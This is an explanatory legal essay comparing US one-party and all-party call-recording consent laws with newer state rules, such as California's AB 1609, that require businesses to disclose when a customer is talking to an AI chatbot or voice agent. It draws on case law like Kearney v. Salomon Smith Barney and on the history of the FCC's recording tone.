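# What the split between one-party and all-party recording consent laws suggests about AI disclosure rules

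## What is a recording consent law, and what is an AI disclosure rule?

A recording consent law specifies who must agree before someone records a conversation. An AI disclosure rule requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. American state laws differ on both, and both differences can affect a single phone call. Suppose a customer in California phones a large company's office in Georgia about a wrong charge on her bill. The call is answered by a voice agent (software that holds a spoken conversation in a synthetic voice), and the company records it. What does the company have to tell her, and which state's law applies?

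Section 632 of the California Penal Code, part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA), makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation "without the consent of all parties" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). Georgia's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, instead lets people record conversations in which they take part. The company is a party to its own phone calls, so it can record her without telling her under Georgia law but not under California law.

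The Supreme Court of California dealt with this pair of states in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). The complaint alleged that a brokerage's Atlanta branch had repeatedly recorded its calls with California clients without telling them. The court held that California law governs such calls, but the brokerage could go on recording every call as long as it told its California clients at the outset. The company must therefore tell the customer with the wrong charge that it is recording.

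Whether she must also be told that the voice is artificial depends partly on the kind of system speaking. Georgia's new AI statute covers companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like conversations with a user. Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, gives its effective date as 1 July 2027. A Georgia House committee's version of *SB 540* expressly excluded customer-service chatbots that do not sustain a relationship with the user, a description that seems to fit a system handling a billing call.

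California has two statutes that might apply. The older one, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot online to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote, but only if whoever uses the bot intends to mislead people about its artificial identity. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines "online" as on a public website or app, so the statute doesn't seem to cover an ordinary phone call. The newer statute, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Customer Service Wait Times*), does cover phone calls. Under its text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would likely mistake the chatbot for a human, the business must clearly disclose that it is not one, in the same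 medium as the conversation, which on a phone call presumably means out loud.

So AB 1609 requires a company with $600 million in revenue and a convincing voice agent to give her a disclosure, but not a company with $400 million and the same agent. The smaller company may still have to disclose under federal law. The law firm DLA Piper argues in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general federal law against deceptive business practices, will often require disclosure, depending on whether the chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what the customer does.

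A greeting of a dozen words could tell her about both the recording and the AI. But the duties to disclose them come from different statutes, which apply under different conditions and give different people the right to complain.

### One party, all parties, and the trouble with "two-party"

Under one-party consent, a person may record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant may be the person recording. This is the federal minimum and the rule in most states. Someone outside the conversation still almost always breaks the law by recording it if no participant has consented and they could not naturally overhear it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to the Reporter’s Recording Guide*. Under all-party consent, which about eleven states mainly follow, every participant must agree.

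Lawyers and journalists often call all-party consent "two-party consent". *Off the record and on the QT*, an article in Advocate Magazine, still described California as a "two-party" jurisdiction in June 2026. The label is accurate for a call between two people, but on a five-person call it wrongly suggests that the person recording needs only one other participant to agree, when all four others must. Under one-party consent, any participant could record without the others' agreement, so the difference between the rules grows with the size of the call.

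California's section 632 also requires that the communication be "confidential," which the Supreme Court of California takes to mean that a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The subject doesn't have to be intimate. Section 632.7 covers calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, and its text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) contains no confidentiality condition. In *Smith v. LoanMe*, which the law firm Paul Hastings summarizes, the state's supreme court held that section 632.7 applies to the people on the call as well as to outsiders who intercept it, rejecting a lower court's view that it covered only outsiders. If the customer with the wrong charge is on her mobile, arguing that a billing query was never confidential won't help the company.

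AI disclosure rules have no standard pair of labels like "one-party" and "all-party." They differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. Under AB 1609, the trigger is the likelihood that a reasonable person will be misled. In other states, it is the start of the interaction or a direct question from the customer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act uses a different trigger.

### Notice, consent and an alternative

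Giving notice means telling the other person a fact. Obtaining consent means getting their agreement, which they are free to withhold. Offering an alternative means giving someone who dislikes the arrangement another way to do the same thing, such as talking to a human agent. Discussions of recording and of AI tend not to distinguish these three, partly because a single announcement often does more than one of them.

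California's rules for prerecorded phone calls treat notice and consent as separate requirements, and giving notice does not count as getting consent. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1609, the announcement that opens such a call must ask for the person's consent to hear the message and, if the message uses an artificial voice, say so.

Conversely, apparent consent can fail to make up for a missing notice. The Federal Communications Commission requires broadcasters to tell people at the beginning of a phone call that the station will or may broadcast it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes a radio host who identified himself and his station at the start of a call with local officials but mentioned the broadcast only midway through. The officials kept talking once they knew, but the commission still upheld a $4,000 fine.

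In everyday business, all-party consent works as a notice rule, because people who hear an announcement and stay on the line count as having agreed, even if they never say yes. Under the act that the Washington State Legislature (1977) passed, consent "shall be considered obtained" once one participant has announced to all the others, in any reasonably effective way, that a recording is about to begin. The Washington State Legislature has kept that clause in the current code.

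An announcement has nearly the same effect in California, so a company can use the same wording there, but the legal reasoning is less direct. California's statute has no clause that turns an announcement into consent. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that a customer who has heard the announcement can no longer reasonably expect that the company is not recording, so the call is no longer confidential and section 632 no longer applies. That reasoning doesn't obviously extend to mobile phones, because section 632.7 doesn't require the call to be confidential. For those calls, a company would seem to need to argue that the customer implicitly consented by continuing to talk after learning of the recording.

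Notice does not always count as consent. The Washington State Attorney General concluded in an opinion that mere awareness of a recording is not consent, except to the limited extent that the statute provides. On that view, a participant who happens to notice a tape recorder on the table is in a different position from one who has heard an announcement.

If the customer objects to the recording, she "simply may decline to continue" the call, according to the Supreme Court of California. The court's account of the statute includes no duty for the company to offer her an unrecorded line, and hanging up isn't much of a remedy if she needs the charge taken off her bill.

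She is better off with the voice agent, even though AB 1609 never mentions her consent to talking with an AI. Under the text that CalMatters reproduces, a large business must let customers ask for a human during its regular business hours through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. It must then make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. The recording consent law lets her only accept the recording or end the call, while AB 1609 requires disclosure and also gives her a way to ask for a human. Most AI disclosure rules don't include that second requirement, and the duty to disclose and the duty to provide a human are best treated separately, even when one statute contains both.

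### What the two kinds of law have in common

Both kinds of law deal with a fact that one side of a conversation knows and the other may not. A company knows when it is recording a call and when the voice on the call is synthetic, but the customer can't reliably detect either.

A simple disclosure also satisfies both kinds of law. A business that announces its recording at the start of the call does not violate section 632. Under California's older bot statute, whoever uses a bot is not liable "if the person discloses that it is a bot", in the text published by Public.Law. Neither law stops a business that has made the disclosure from recording or using a bot. Both laws depend, at least in part, on a reasonable person assuming, if nobody says anything, that no one is recording or that the voice belongs to a human.

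Phone calls and chats often cross borders, so each state has to decide whom its rule protects. California's own rules differ somewhat on this. The reasoning in *Kearney* concerned California residents who were in California during the call. AB 1609 defines a customer as someone who resides in California, based on the address on the account. If the customer with the wrong charge calls from a hotel in Atlanta, AB 1609 still covers her, but the argument for applying California's recording rule is much weaker.

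The main difference is that a recording consent law concerns what someone keeps from a conversation, while an AI disclosure rule concerns who or what is speaking. The conversation would have gone the same way without the recorder, but afterwards the company has a copy it can replay, search or produce in a dispute. California's legislators said in 1967 that they were responding to new devices for eavesdropping on private communications. The worry behind an AI disclosure rule is mostly about what the customer believes during the conversation, how far she trusts the answers, and perhaps what she agrees to buy. That worry would arise even if the company kept no record of the call. Recording and the use of AI can also occur separately, since a human agent can record a call and an AI voice agent can leave no recording.

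### Who can sue, and whose law applies

Private rights of action and statutory damages come up repeatedly in both fields. A private right of action allows individuals, not only public officials, to sue over a violation. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by law for each violation, which the violator owes even if the victim can't prove any loss. CIPA has both. The version that the Supreme Court of California quoted in 2006 allowed an injured person to claim $5,000 or three times the actual damages, whichever was greater.

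A customer can sue a company for secretly recording her, but AB 1609 doesn't let her sue if the company hides that the voice is an AI. Only a public prosecutor can act on that violation, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. California's companion chatbot statute, by contrast, lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, though it generally excludes customer service bots (Mayer Brown, 2025).

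Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal "floor" lets states set stricter rules, while a federal "ceiling" does not. The Federal Wiretap Act of 1968 is a floor, so California can require all-party consent even though federal law requires the consent of only one party. Whether Congress will set a floor or a ceiling for AI disclosure, or neither, is still in dispute.

Choice of law is how a court decides which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute that involves several. In *Kearney*, the court compared how much each state's policy would be weakened if the other state's law applied. California's law would have little effect on Georgia's policy, since companies in Georgia could keep recording if they made an announcement. Applying Georgia's law would have seriously weakened California's privacy law, because any company could have avoided it by answering the phone from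 another state. The court did not make the brokerage pay damages for its past recordings, because nobody could have been sure beforehand which state's law applied.

### Why compare them

AI disclosure rules are new and multiplying quickly. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and Washington's chatbot law follows on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), which also lists private rights of action among the main trends in the new statutes. DLA Piper expects further laws that borrow from the existing ones without matching them. A company that serves customers nationwide must decide whether to write one greeting for all of them or a different one for each state. Legislators must decide who can sue, and whether a disclosure still informs people who have heard it many times.

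States and businesses have faced versions of all these questions about recording since the late 1960s. We can study court decisions, settled business habits and several decades of lawsuits over recording, far more evidence than anyone yet has for AI disclosure.

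## How did American jurisdictions come to split over recording consent?

In 1947 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, decided that anyone recording a call between states had to warn everyone on it. California passed a law in 1967 requiring everyone's consent to a recording, but a year later Congress passed one that lets a participant record in secret. The states have never agreed on one rule, and a few apply one to in-person conversations and the other to phone calls.

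### The beep tone

The FCC began its inquiry in 1945 because thousands of customers were already using telephone recorders despite the telephone companies' terms of service. These terms, known as tariffs, generally barred any equipment that the company had not supplied or approved. The file behind *Telephone Recording Inquiry* (1983), a White House memo by the future Chief Justice John Roberts, contains the commission's full report. Three large manufacturers estimated that about 19,000 of their recorders were in use in the United States, including about 5,700 that the Army and Navy had bought. The Bell System, by far the largest group of telephone companies, had not enforced its ban during the war.

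The Army had already tried recording calls both with and without notice. When its Signal Corps began recording calls in 1938, switchboard operators told callers they were being recorded. By 1940 demand had grown so much that the corps was putting recorders on individual telephones, and it stopped telling people. In July 1946 a War Department memorandum prohibited Army staff from recording anyone without telling them.

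Nobody before the commission opposed recorders outright. Bell wanted to prohibit any use "without the full knowledge and consent of all parties to the conversation." The manufacturers replied that phone calls had never been private, since extension phones, shared lines and monitoring equipment already let people listen unnoticed. Bell answered that some loss of privacy had made cheap service possible for many customers, but that this did not justify a more serious loss to benefit a few. The commission agreed with Bell that everyone on a call should know it was being recorded, but rejected Bell's proposal for telling them.

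The commission chose a repeating tone to warn people that their call was being recorded. Bell had wanted an operator to announce the recorder before each conversation, but the commission thought this too cumbersome and expensive, and noted that the speakers could miss the warning if assistants placed the call for them. A recorded voice repeating "This conversation is being recorded" would have interrupted the speakers for about three seconds each time. Marking recorder owners' names in the telephone directory, as England and Sweden did, would not have warned the people those owners called. Bell objected that the public could not be taught what a musical note meant, but the commission thought an odd recurring sound would make people suspicious enough to ask.

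The order of 26 November 1947, also in Roberts' file, specified a single 0.2-second tone at 1,400 cycles per second, as loud as average telephone speech, every 12 to 15 seconds. In May 1948 the commission widened the interval to 12 to 18 seconds, which made the devices cheaper to manufacture. It also required the telephone companies to supply them.

The recorder manufacturers fought the requirement. Dictaphone asked the commission to drop it, complaining that a mechanical signal would annoy the speakers and make conversations less coherent. SoundScriber and Thomas A. Edison, Inc. wanted permission to sell recorders immediately, with or without the tone, until warning devices were available. The commission refused all three because their requests would have allowed recording without notice.

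The commission conceded more to the telephone companies. It had planned to make them print full-page explanations of the tone in their directories and run a number that people could dial to hear it. After the companies objected to the expense, it required only "an appropriate publicity program." The scheme depended on people recognizing the tone, but the commission left much of the teaching to companies that had doubted the public could be taught to recognize it.

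The rule also covered few conversations. It applied only to interstate and foreign calls, and Bell estimated that interstate long-distance calls made up 1.3 percent of all calls in 1944. The commission expressly left calls within a state to state and local regulators. So even when the federal rule required notice to everybody, states could make different rules for nearly all the calls Americans made.

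Enforcement was weak as well. The commission required telephone companies to prohibit recording without the tone in their tariffs, but it didn't directly prohibit customers from doing so. Violators risked losing their telephone service. Roberts wrote in 1983 that they faced no other penalty, but Commissioner Kenneth Cox had pointed out, in a statement attached to the FCC's *Amendment of Part 64 of the Commission's Rules* (1967), that they also risked an injunction, and that a telephone company that failed to enforce its tariff risked civil and criminal penalties. Cox admitted, however, that the commission had no staff to police customers, and predicted that a direct prohibition would be "a dead letter."

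The 1967 proposal addressed a gap in the tariffs, which bound customers but not the telephone companies. Bell told the commission that it always used the tone when it recorded calls, but the General Telephone System, which had more than 6.6 million telephones in parts of 32 states, did not. Commissioner Lee Loevinger dissented, calling it a "pointless gesture" to regulate the telephone companies while doing nothing more about their customers, who were the more likely offenders. The commission adopted the rule that summer.

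### What became of the tone

Roberts wrote his memo on 23 December 1983. His file also contains draft statements for Charles Wick, the director of the United States Information Agency, who had recorded some of his own phone calls and often but not always told the other person. Roberts advised that federal law did not prohibit such recording unless it served a criminal, tortious or otherwise injurious purpose. The FCC's tone requirement still applied, but Roberts noted that the commission had proposed in November 1983 to rescind it, saying that it was unenforceable and that Congress had since dealt with the issue.

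The requirement for ordinary customers had disappeared by December 2006, when the FCC told consumers in *Recording Telephone Conversations* that it had no rules on recording by individuals. The rule for telephone companies lasted longer in a looser form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a company could get everyone's consent beforehand, announce the recording at the start of the call, or use the tone.

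In 2013 the FCC agreed to stop applying even that version, at the request of the trade association USTelecom. California's utilities regulator objected that the Federal Wiretap Act protects consumers less, because it requires only one participant to know about the recording. The commission replied that federal and state laws now dealt with the matter "in a more comprehensive fashion." It added that it was not expressing a preference for one-party consent or preempting stricter state laws. *Modernizing Common Carrier Rules* (2015) proposed deleting the unused text. The proposal received no comments, and the commission deleted the text in a 2017 order of the same name.

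The Wiretap Act is more comprehensive in some ways, since it covers far more than telephone companies and carries criminal penalties. But California's regulator had a point, because the tone was meant to inform everyone on the call, whereas the act mainly protects the people on a call from outsiders and does little to protect them from each other.

### California in 1967, Congress in 1968

California switched from one-party to all-party consent. In *People v. Guzman* (2019), the state's supreme court said one purpose of CIPA was to replace earlier laws that let people record phone calls with one participant's consent. In 1967, legislators wrote in section 630 of the Penal Code that the growing use of eavesdropping devices "cannot be tolerated in a free and civilized society."

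Section 631 of CIPA prohibits wiretapping without the consent of all parties. Section 632 protects confidential conversations from eavesdroppers and from participants who record them in secret. Its definition of "confidential" expressly excludes public gatherings and official proceedings open to the public (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 690*, 2026).

California's legislature added section 632.7, on mobile and cordless calls, in 1992. That section applies even to calls that aren't confidential, so the law may cover a conversation that nobody wants to keep private if it takes place on a mobile but not if it takes place on a landline.

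Congress passed the Federal Wiretap Act in June 1968. As the California Supreme Court summarized it in 1974, the act prohibits intercepting wire and oral communications, or disclosing or using what an interception reveals, except with a court's authorization and in some other limited cases. One of those exceptions, section 2511(2)(d) of title 18 of the United States Code, is the source of one-party consent. The provision, which Roberts quoted in his memo, allows a person "not acting under color of law," meaning without government authority, to intercept a communication if he or she "is a party to the communication" or if one of the parties "has given prior consent."

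In the 1983 text, the permission did not cover an interception made to commit a crime, a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue), or "any other injurious act." Congress removed the vague last phrase in 1986. Because the limit depends on the recorder's purpose, the exception protects someone who records a call to keep accurate notes but not someone who records the same call to blackmail the other speaker. About a dozen one-party states have a similar limit in their own laws, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

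Congress did not require the states to copy its rule. The Senate committee that reported the bill wrote that states could adopt stricter laws or none at all, but not looser ones. The committee was discussing state laws on police wiretaps, and courts have applied the idea more widely. In *People v. Jones*, prosecutors argued that federal law had displaced California's rule excluding wiretap evidence. The court disagreed because federal law would displace a state law only if the two conflicted or the state law was more permissive, and California's section 631 was stricter. In 1978 the California Supreme Court repeated its earlier conclusion that Congress had not meant the act to displace all state law on the subject.

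California had acted before Congress, so the split predates the federal law, but that law made the split easy to maintain. A legislature could copy the federal rule, as the District of Columbia did, or require everyone's consent, or do nothing. Vermont still has no recording statute, so only federal law applies there.

### Why the number of all-party states is disputed

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Wiretap Laws in the United States* lists 13 all-party states. Oxford University Press's *States That Require Consent of All Parties for Taping*, a guide for reporters, lists 12, the same number that California's utilities regulator gave the FCC. The two lists share 11 states: California, Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Kilpatrick Townsend adds Delaware and Oregon, and Oxford University Press adds Michigan,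 for a combined total of 14.

Those three states are hard to classify because none has one clear rule for every recording. Some states on each list don't either. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes each state's rules, and a few states divide theirs as follows.

| State | In person | By phone | On which list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | One party | All parties to avoid a lawsuit, one party to avoid a crime | Both |
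| Nevada | One party | All parties | Both |
| Oregon | Recorder must inform everyone | One party | Kilpatrick Townsend only |
| Delaware | Two statutes conflict | Two statutes conflict | Kilpatrick Townsend only |
| Michigan | All parties for outsiders, disputed for participants | All parties for outsiders, disputed for participants | Oxford University Press only |
| Hawaii | One party, but all parties in private places | One party | Neither |

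Nevada lets a participant secretly record a conversation in person but not by phone, and Oregon's rule is nearly the opposite. The two rules are hard to justify under a single theory of privacy. Excluding Connecticut and Nevada, whose all-party rules apply only to phone calls, leaves nine states on the list of all-party states.

In Michigan, the consent required depends on who is recording. The state's eavesdropping statute covers "the private discourse of others," and in *Sullivan v. Gray* (1982) the Michigan Court of Appeals reasoned that participants in a conversation are not listening to the discourse of others. On that reading, participants may record without telling anyone, while an outsider needs everyone's consent. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press still describes the courts as divided. A federal court reached a similar result for Delaware in *United States v. Vespe*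 (1975), even though the state's newer privacy statute appears to require everyone's consent. Delaware's two recording statutes both carry criminal penalties, so the committee advises following the stricter one.

Even a firmly all-party state may be more lenient when a participant makes the recording. New Hampshire reduces unlawful recording from a felony to a misdemeanor if the recorder took part in the conversation or had one participant's consent.

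The count could also go above 14. Neither list includes Missouri, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reads the state's law as generally requiring everyone's consent to record a private conversation in person, though not by phone. A count alone is therefore not much use to someone who wants to record, because the rules depend on the state, the medium and whether that person is taking part in the conversation.

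### Recording laws and the First Amendment

Recording can be part of gathering news or criticizing officials, so a law against it may restrict speech. Illinois had an especially broad law after 1994, when its legislature extended the eavesdropping statute to all conversations, even those no one meant to be private. According to Oxford University Press, a state circuit judge objected to the statute's reach, which included even public meetings.

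The Illinois Supreme Court struck the law down in March 2014 in two cases, *People v. Melongo* and *People v. Clark*. Annabel Melongo had recorded phone calls with a court official about correcting a transcript and posted them online. DeForest Clark had recorded a lawyer and a judge at a child support hearing that had no court reporter. The court accepted that the state could protect private conversations, but it objected that the statute also made it a crime to record a loud argument in the street or a political debate on a college quad, where nobody could expect privacy.

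Illinois legislators passed a narrower law that December. It still requires the consent of all parties, but only when someone surreptitiously records a private conversation or an electronic communication in which people reasonably expect privacy. It is closer to California's section 632, which applies only to confidential communications.

Oregon's law survived a challenge even though it covers conversations in public places. Project Veritas, an organization known for undercover recordings, sued over the requirement that people in a face-to-face conversation be "specifically informed" of a recording. At first, Project Veritas won. In July 2023 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in its favor. The panel thought the law treated recordings differently according to their content, so the state needed a compelling reason for it. According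 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the panel found that Oregon had no compelling interest in protecting "conversational privacy" in places open to the public.

A larger Ninth Circuit panel reheard *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* and upheld Oregon's law in January 2025. The majority held that the law was content-neutral, so the state had to satisfy a less demanding test. It found that Oregon had a significant interest in making sure people know when someone is recording them, and that Project Veritas could still gather news in other ways, including by recording openly.

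The difference between notice and consent may help explain why courts upheld Oregon's law but struck down Illinois's. Under the old Illinois law, one unwilling speaker could prevent a recording, even an open one in a public place. Oregon's law only requires the person recording to tell the others, even if they object. It also has exceptions, including one for openly recording police officers at work. The comparison is limited because the decisions came from a state court and a federal court that do not bind each other. But it suggests that a duty to inform people is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to get their permission.

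### Have the states converged since 1968?

The states' laws have converged very little. Florida switched from one-party to all-party consent in 1974, after Congress had adopted the one-party rule. In 1983, Roberts named California and Florida as states that went further than federal law, and both still do. Illinois narrowed its statute after losing in court but kept all-party consent. Federal law has moved further from the all-party states because the FCC dropped its tone requirement and Congress never replaced it with another general duty to tell everyone on a call that it is being recorded.

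Federal law sets only a minimum standard, so one-party and all-party states can keep their own rules indefinitely. The FCC was careful to preserve this arrangement when it dropped its own recording rule. Business practice has become more uniform than the law. USTelecom acknowledged to the FCC that companies of all kinds commonly warn callers about recording. The commission therefore doubted that its old rule was much of a burden, except on telephone companies operating only in one-party states.

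## How did businesses comply when a call crossed state lines?

Many businesses settled on playing the same announcement about recording to every caller, wherever the caller is. The announcement was already familiar in California by July 2006, when the state's supreme court applied California's all-party rule to the Atlanta brokerage in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney*. That ruling made it risky to leave the announcement out.

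### The Atlanta brokers and the "gotcha"

Kelly Kearney and Mark Levy, who worked in California, opened accounts with the Atlanta office of the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney. They alleged that they could exercise their stock options from WorldCom, which had bought their employer in 1996, only through that brokerage. They later accused it of fraud and other misconduct in a case before the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory body for brokers. During that dispute they apparently learned that the Atlanta office had been taping calls with California clients. They sued on behalf of all the office's California clients, seeking an injunction against further secret recording and money for the recordings already made.

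The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and in 2004 the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal. The appeal judges accepted that California had a legitimate interest in stopping people from recording its residents without their consent. But they counted about 40 jurisdictions that allowed recording with one party's consent and only about a dozen states that didn't. If California's law governed these calls, the minority's rule would prevail whenever the two conflicted, and the judges thought only Congress should impose that.

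They also thought it perfectly understandable that a brokerage would tape its clients, in case one later claimed that a broker had misunderstood an order. They wrote that letting clients sue in their home state over recordings that were legal in Georgia would "bless a legalistic 'gotcha.'" They had a point, since a manager in Atlanta who looked up Georgia's statute would have found express permission to record.

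### Choosing between two laws

The Supreme Court of California reversed most of that decision. It used a three-step method called governmental interest analysis, which California courts had adopted in 1967 to replace an older rule that applied the law of the place where the wrong occurred.

The court first asked whether the two states' laws differed. They differed on consent, but neither statute mentioned interstate calls, so the court had to decide whether each covered them. It concluded that both did. The brokerage objected that California was regulating conduct outside its borders. The court replied that a person who secretly records a Californian from another state acts within California, just as a person in Nevada does by shooting someone across the border in California.

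In the second step, the court asked whether both states had a real interest in the outcome. Kearney and Levy argued that Georgia had none, because its statute protects privacy and no one in Georgia had lost any privacy. The court disagreed because Georgia's statute also sets rules for people who record there, and the state could have a legitimate interest in protecting anyone who had relied on those rules.

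Because both states had a stake, the court moved to the third step, comparative impairment, in which it weighs which state's policy would suffer more, not which policy is better. The court first used this test in 1976, in a case about a Nevada casino that had allegedly served a drunk customer who then drove and injured a Californian in California. Nevada, unlike California, protected tavern owners from such lawsuits. The court applied California's law because the casino had advertised for California customers, and Nevada would lose its protection only for taverns that did the same.

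Applying Georgia's law to the Atlanta recordings would have badly damaged California's policy. Assembly Speaker Jesse Unruh, CIPA's principal author, had listed the switch to all-party consent first among the bill's major changes when he described them to a Senate committee. Many companies that served Californians already had telephone operators in other states. Companies that stayed in California would also have been at a disadvantage in disputes with customers, because an out-of-state rival could record calls secretly, produce the recordings that helped it, and destroy the rest.

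Georgia had much less to lose from California's law. Nobody there would lose any privacy, and the brokerage could confine the change to calls with California clients, whom it could identify by caller ID or by asking. It could also keep taping those calls if it told the clients. The tapes would protect it just as well against false claims, which was the appeal judges' reason for defending taping. Georgia businesses would lose only the freedom to record Californians in secret, which the court considered a "relatively minor impairment" of Georgia's interests.

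The comparison clearly favored California because its consent rule works in practice as a notice rule. Georgia would have had a much stronger case if California had banned recording altogether or required a signed form.

### Future calls and past calls

The court then let the claim for an injunction go forward under California law but applied Georgia law to the claim for money. It did so because the law had been uncertain and damages could not deter recordings that the brokerage had already made. The decision put companies that did business in California on notice that they could owe damages for future violations. This partly answered the appeal judges' complaint about a "gotcha," because companies could now know the rule in advance. Kearney had settled with the brokerage by then, so Levy continued the lawsuit.

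The earlier decisions that made the law uncertain had gone several ways.

| Court | Person recording was in | Person recorded was in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court in Texas, 1982 | Texas (one-party) | California (all-party) | Texas law applied |
| Federal court in Massachusetts, 1986 | Rhode Island (one-party) | Massachusetts (all-party) | Rhode Island law applied |
| Federal court in New York, 1990 | An all-party state | A one-party state | No claim |
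| Florida appeals court, 1998 | Georgia (one-party) | Florida (all-party) | Florida law applied |
| Federal court in Massachusetts, 1999 | England | Massachusetts (all-party) | Massachusetts law did not apply |

The Massachusetts judges applied the law of the place where the recorder was, even though this left residents of their own all-party state without a remedy. Under that approach, a company can choose which recording law applies by choosing where to put its call center. The New York decision is consistent with *Kearney* because both outcomes depended on the law where the recorded person was, although it looks as unfavorable to privacy as the Massachusetts decision.

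None of these cases involved a business that routinely recorded its customers. After 2006, the lenient rulings offered little protection to a national company, because a customer in California could sue it there.

### Can one state do this to the others?

The brokerage also argued that federal law prevented California from applying its rule. The court rejected the claim that the Federal Wiretap Act displaced CIPA, a position it had held since 1974, and added that Georgia's courts had rejected the same argument about Georgia's statute. The brokerage also pointed to an NASD rule that required some firms to tape all their brokers' calls with customers, but it wasn't one of those firms, and the rule didn't stop them from telling customers about the taping. In 1998 the NASD had advised them to do so "in each case," because it was unclear which state's law governed an interstate call.

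The brokerage's other constitutional argument relied on the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from it a rule, known as the dormant commerce clause, that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The brokerage cited *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court wrote that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders. The California court answered that a call with a Californian isn't wholly outside California, and that *Healy* concerned a law that affected prices in other states. But it left the brokerage a chance to prove later that it couldn't obey California's law without also changing how it treated clients elsewhere, and that this burden clearly outweighed the law's benefit.

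Other companies tried similar arguments. In *Zephyr v. Saxon Mortgage Services, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to dismiss a case about calls a mortgage company made from Texas, noting that the company had presented no evidence of what compliance would cost. Omni, a hotel company with a call center in Nebraska, had a better argument. It said it could not tell where a mobile caller was, so California's law would force it to warn callers from every state.

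In *Ades v. Omni Hotels Management Corp* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California left open whether Omni could determine where its callers were. The plaintiffs had suggested using a service that finds the nearest cell tower, asking callers by keypad or voice, or checking their area codes. The judge held that even if Omni found it more convenient to warn every caller about recording, that would be a business decision, not a constitutional violation by California.

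In 2023 the US Supreme Court made the commerce clause argument harder still. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* concerned a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even on farms in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere.

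The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how heavy a burden a state may impose. Goldsmith and Volokh, in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, treat an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch and three colleagues as controlling. In Gorsuch's view, out-of-state farmers could give all their pigs the space California required, separate the pork bound for California from the rest, or leave the California market. A company that records calls has similar options. It can tell every caller about the recording, tell only callers from all-party states, or stop recording those callers.

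*Ross* doesn't settle everything. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not explain how to treat state laws that impose conflicting requirements. Neither problem seems serious for recording. One-party laws permit secret recording but don't require it, so a company that tells everyone on the call about the recording breaks no state's recording law. Giving that notice in a sentence at the start of a call is also a much lighter burden than rebuilding a pig barn.

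### One announcement for everyone

Within two weeks of the *Kearney* decision, the New York law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel advised in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney, Inc* (2006) that the ruling mattered to any business that routinely records calls, and that it might also apply to calls to other states. In *California Supreme Court Applies Electronic-Recording Statute*, Sager and Wickers (2006) listed telemarketers, reporters and producers of reality shows among those affected, but said many businesses might not have to change much because an announcement at the start of the call was enough.

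A company that wants to warn only Californians has to identify them. Area codes are unreliable because people keep their mobile numbers when they move and carry their phones when they travel. Telling every caller about the recording takes about as long as asking each one "Where are you calling from?", and it avoids the legal exposure that a wrong answer would create.

Omni began playing an automated announcement to everyone after its customers sued. It complained that the lawsuit had "coerced" it into doing so, but the plaintiffs said the change had taken about an hour of one employee's time. Omni also undermined its own case by offering evidence that the warning wouldn't change callers' behavior, which suggested that the warning wasn't much of a burden.

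Defense lawyers recommend announcing that a call is being recorded, even to companies that may not legally need to do so on every call. In June 2026, a federal magistrate judge ruled for Papa John's and the company that ran its call centers because the agents used computers, and California's section 632.7 lists only landline, cellular and cordless phones. The customers had argued that the section applied regardless of the technology used by the other party to the call, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call recording law to traditional phones*.

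Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) calls the ruling a "powerful shield" but still recommends that companies play a recording notice that callers can't skip before any agent joins the line. That seems prudent, since section 632 covers confidential calls on any type of telephone.

### How common is the announcement?

There seems to be no good measurement of how businesses complied. In 2006 the Supreme Court of California said that Californians were "accustomed" to hearing an announcement whenever a business intended to record them, but it cited no survey. The appeal judges had instead suggested that a brokerage's clients know it records their calls even if nobody tells them. *The Case for Call Recording*, an article in the trade publication Speech Technology, says that "just about every" call to a business starts with the warning. That is also an impression, although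 it agrees with what the trade association USTelecom told the FCC.

Google's *About call recording* says that the company records a small percentage of the calls people make from certain ads in the United States, and that those callers hear a short message first. It mentions no difference between states.

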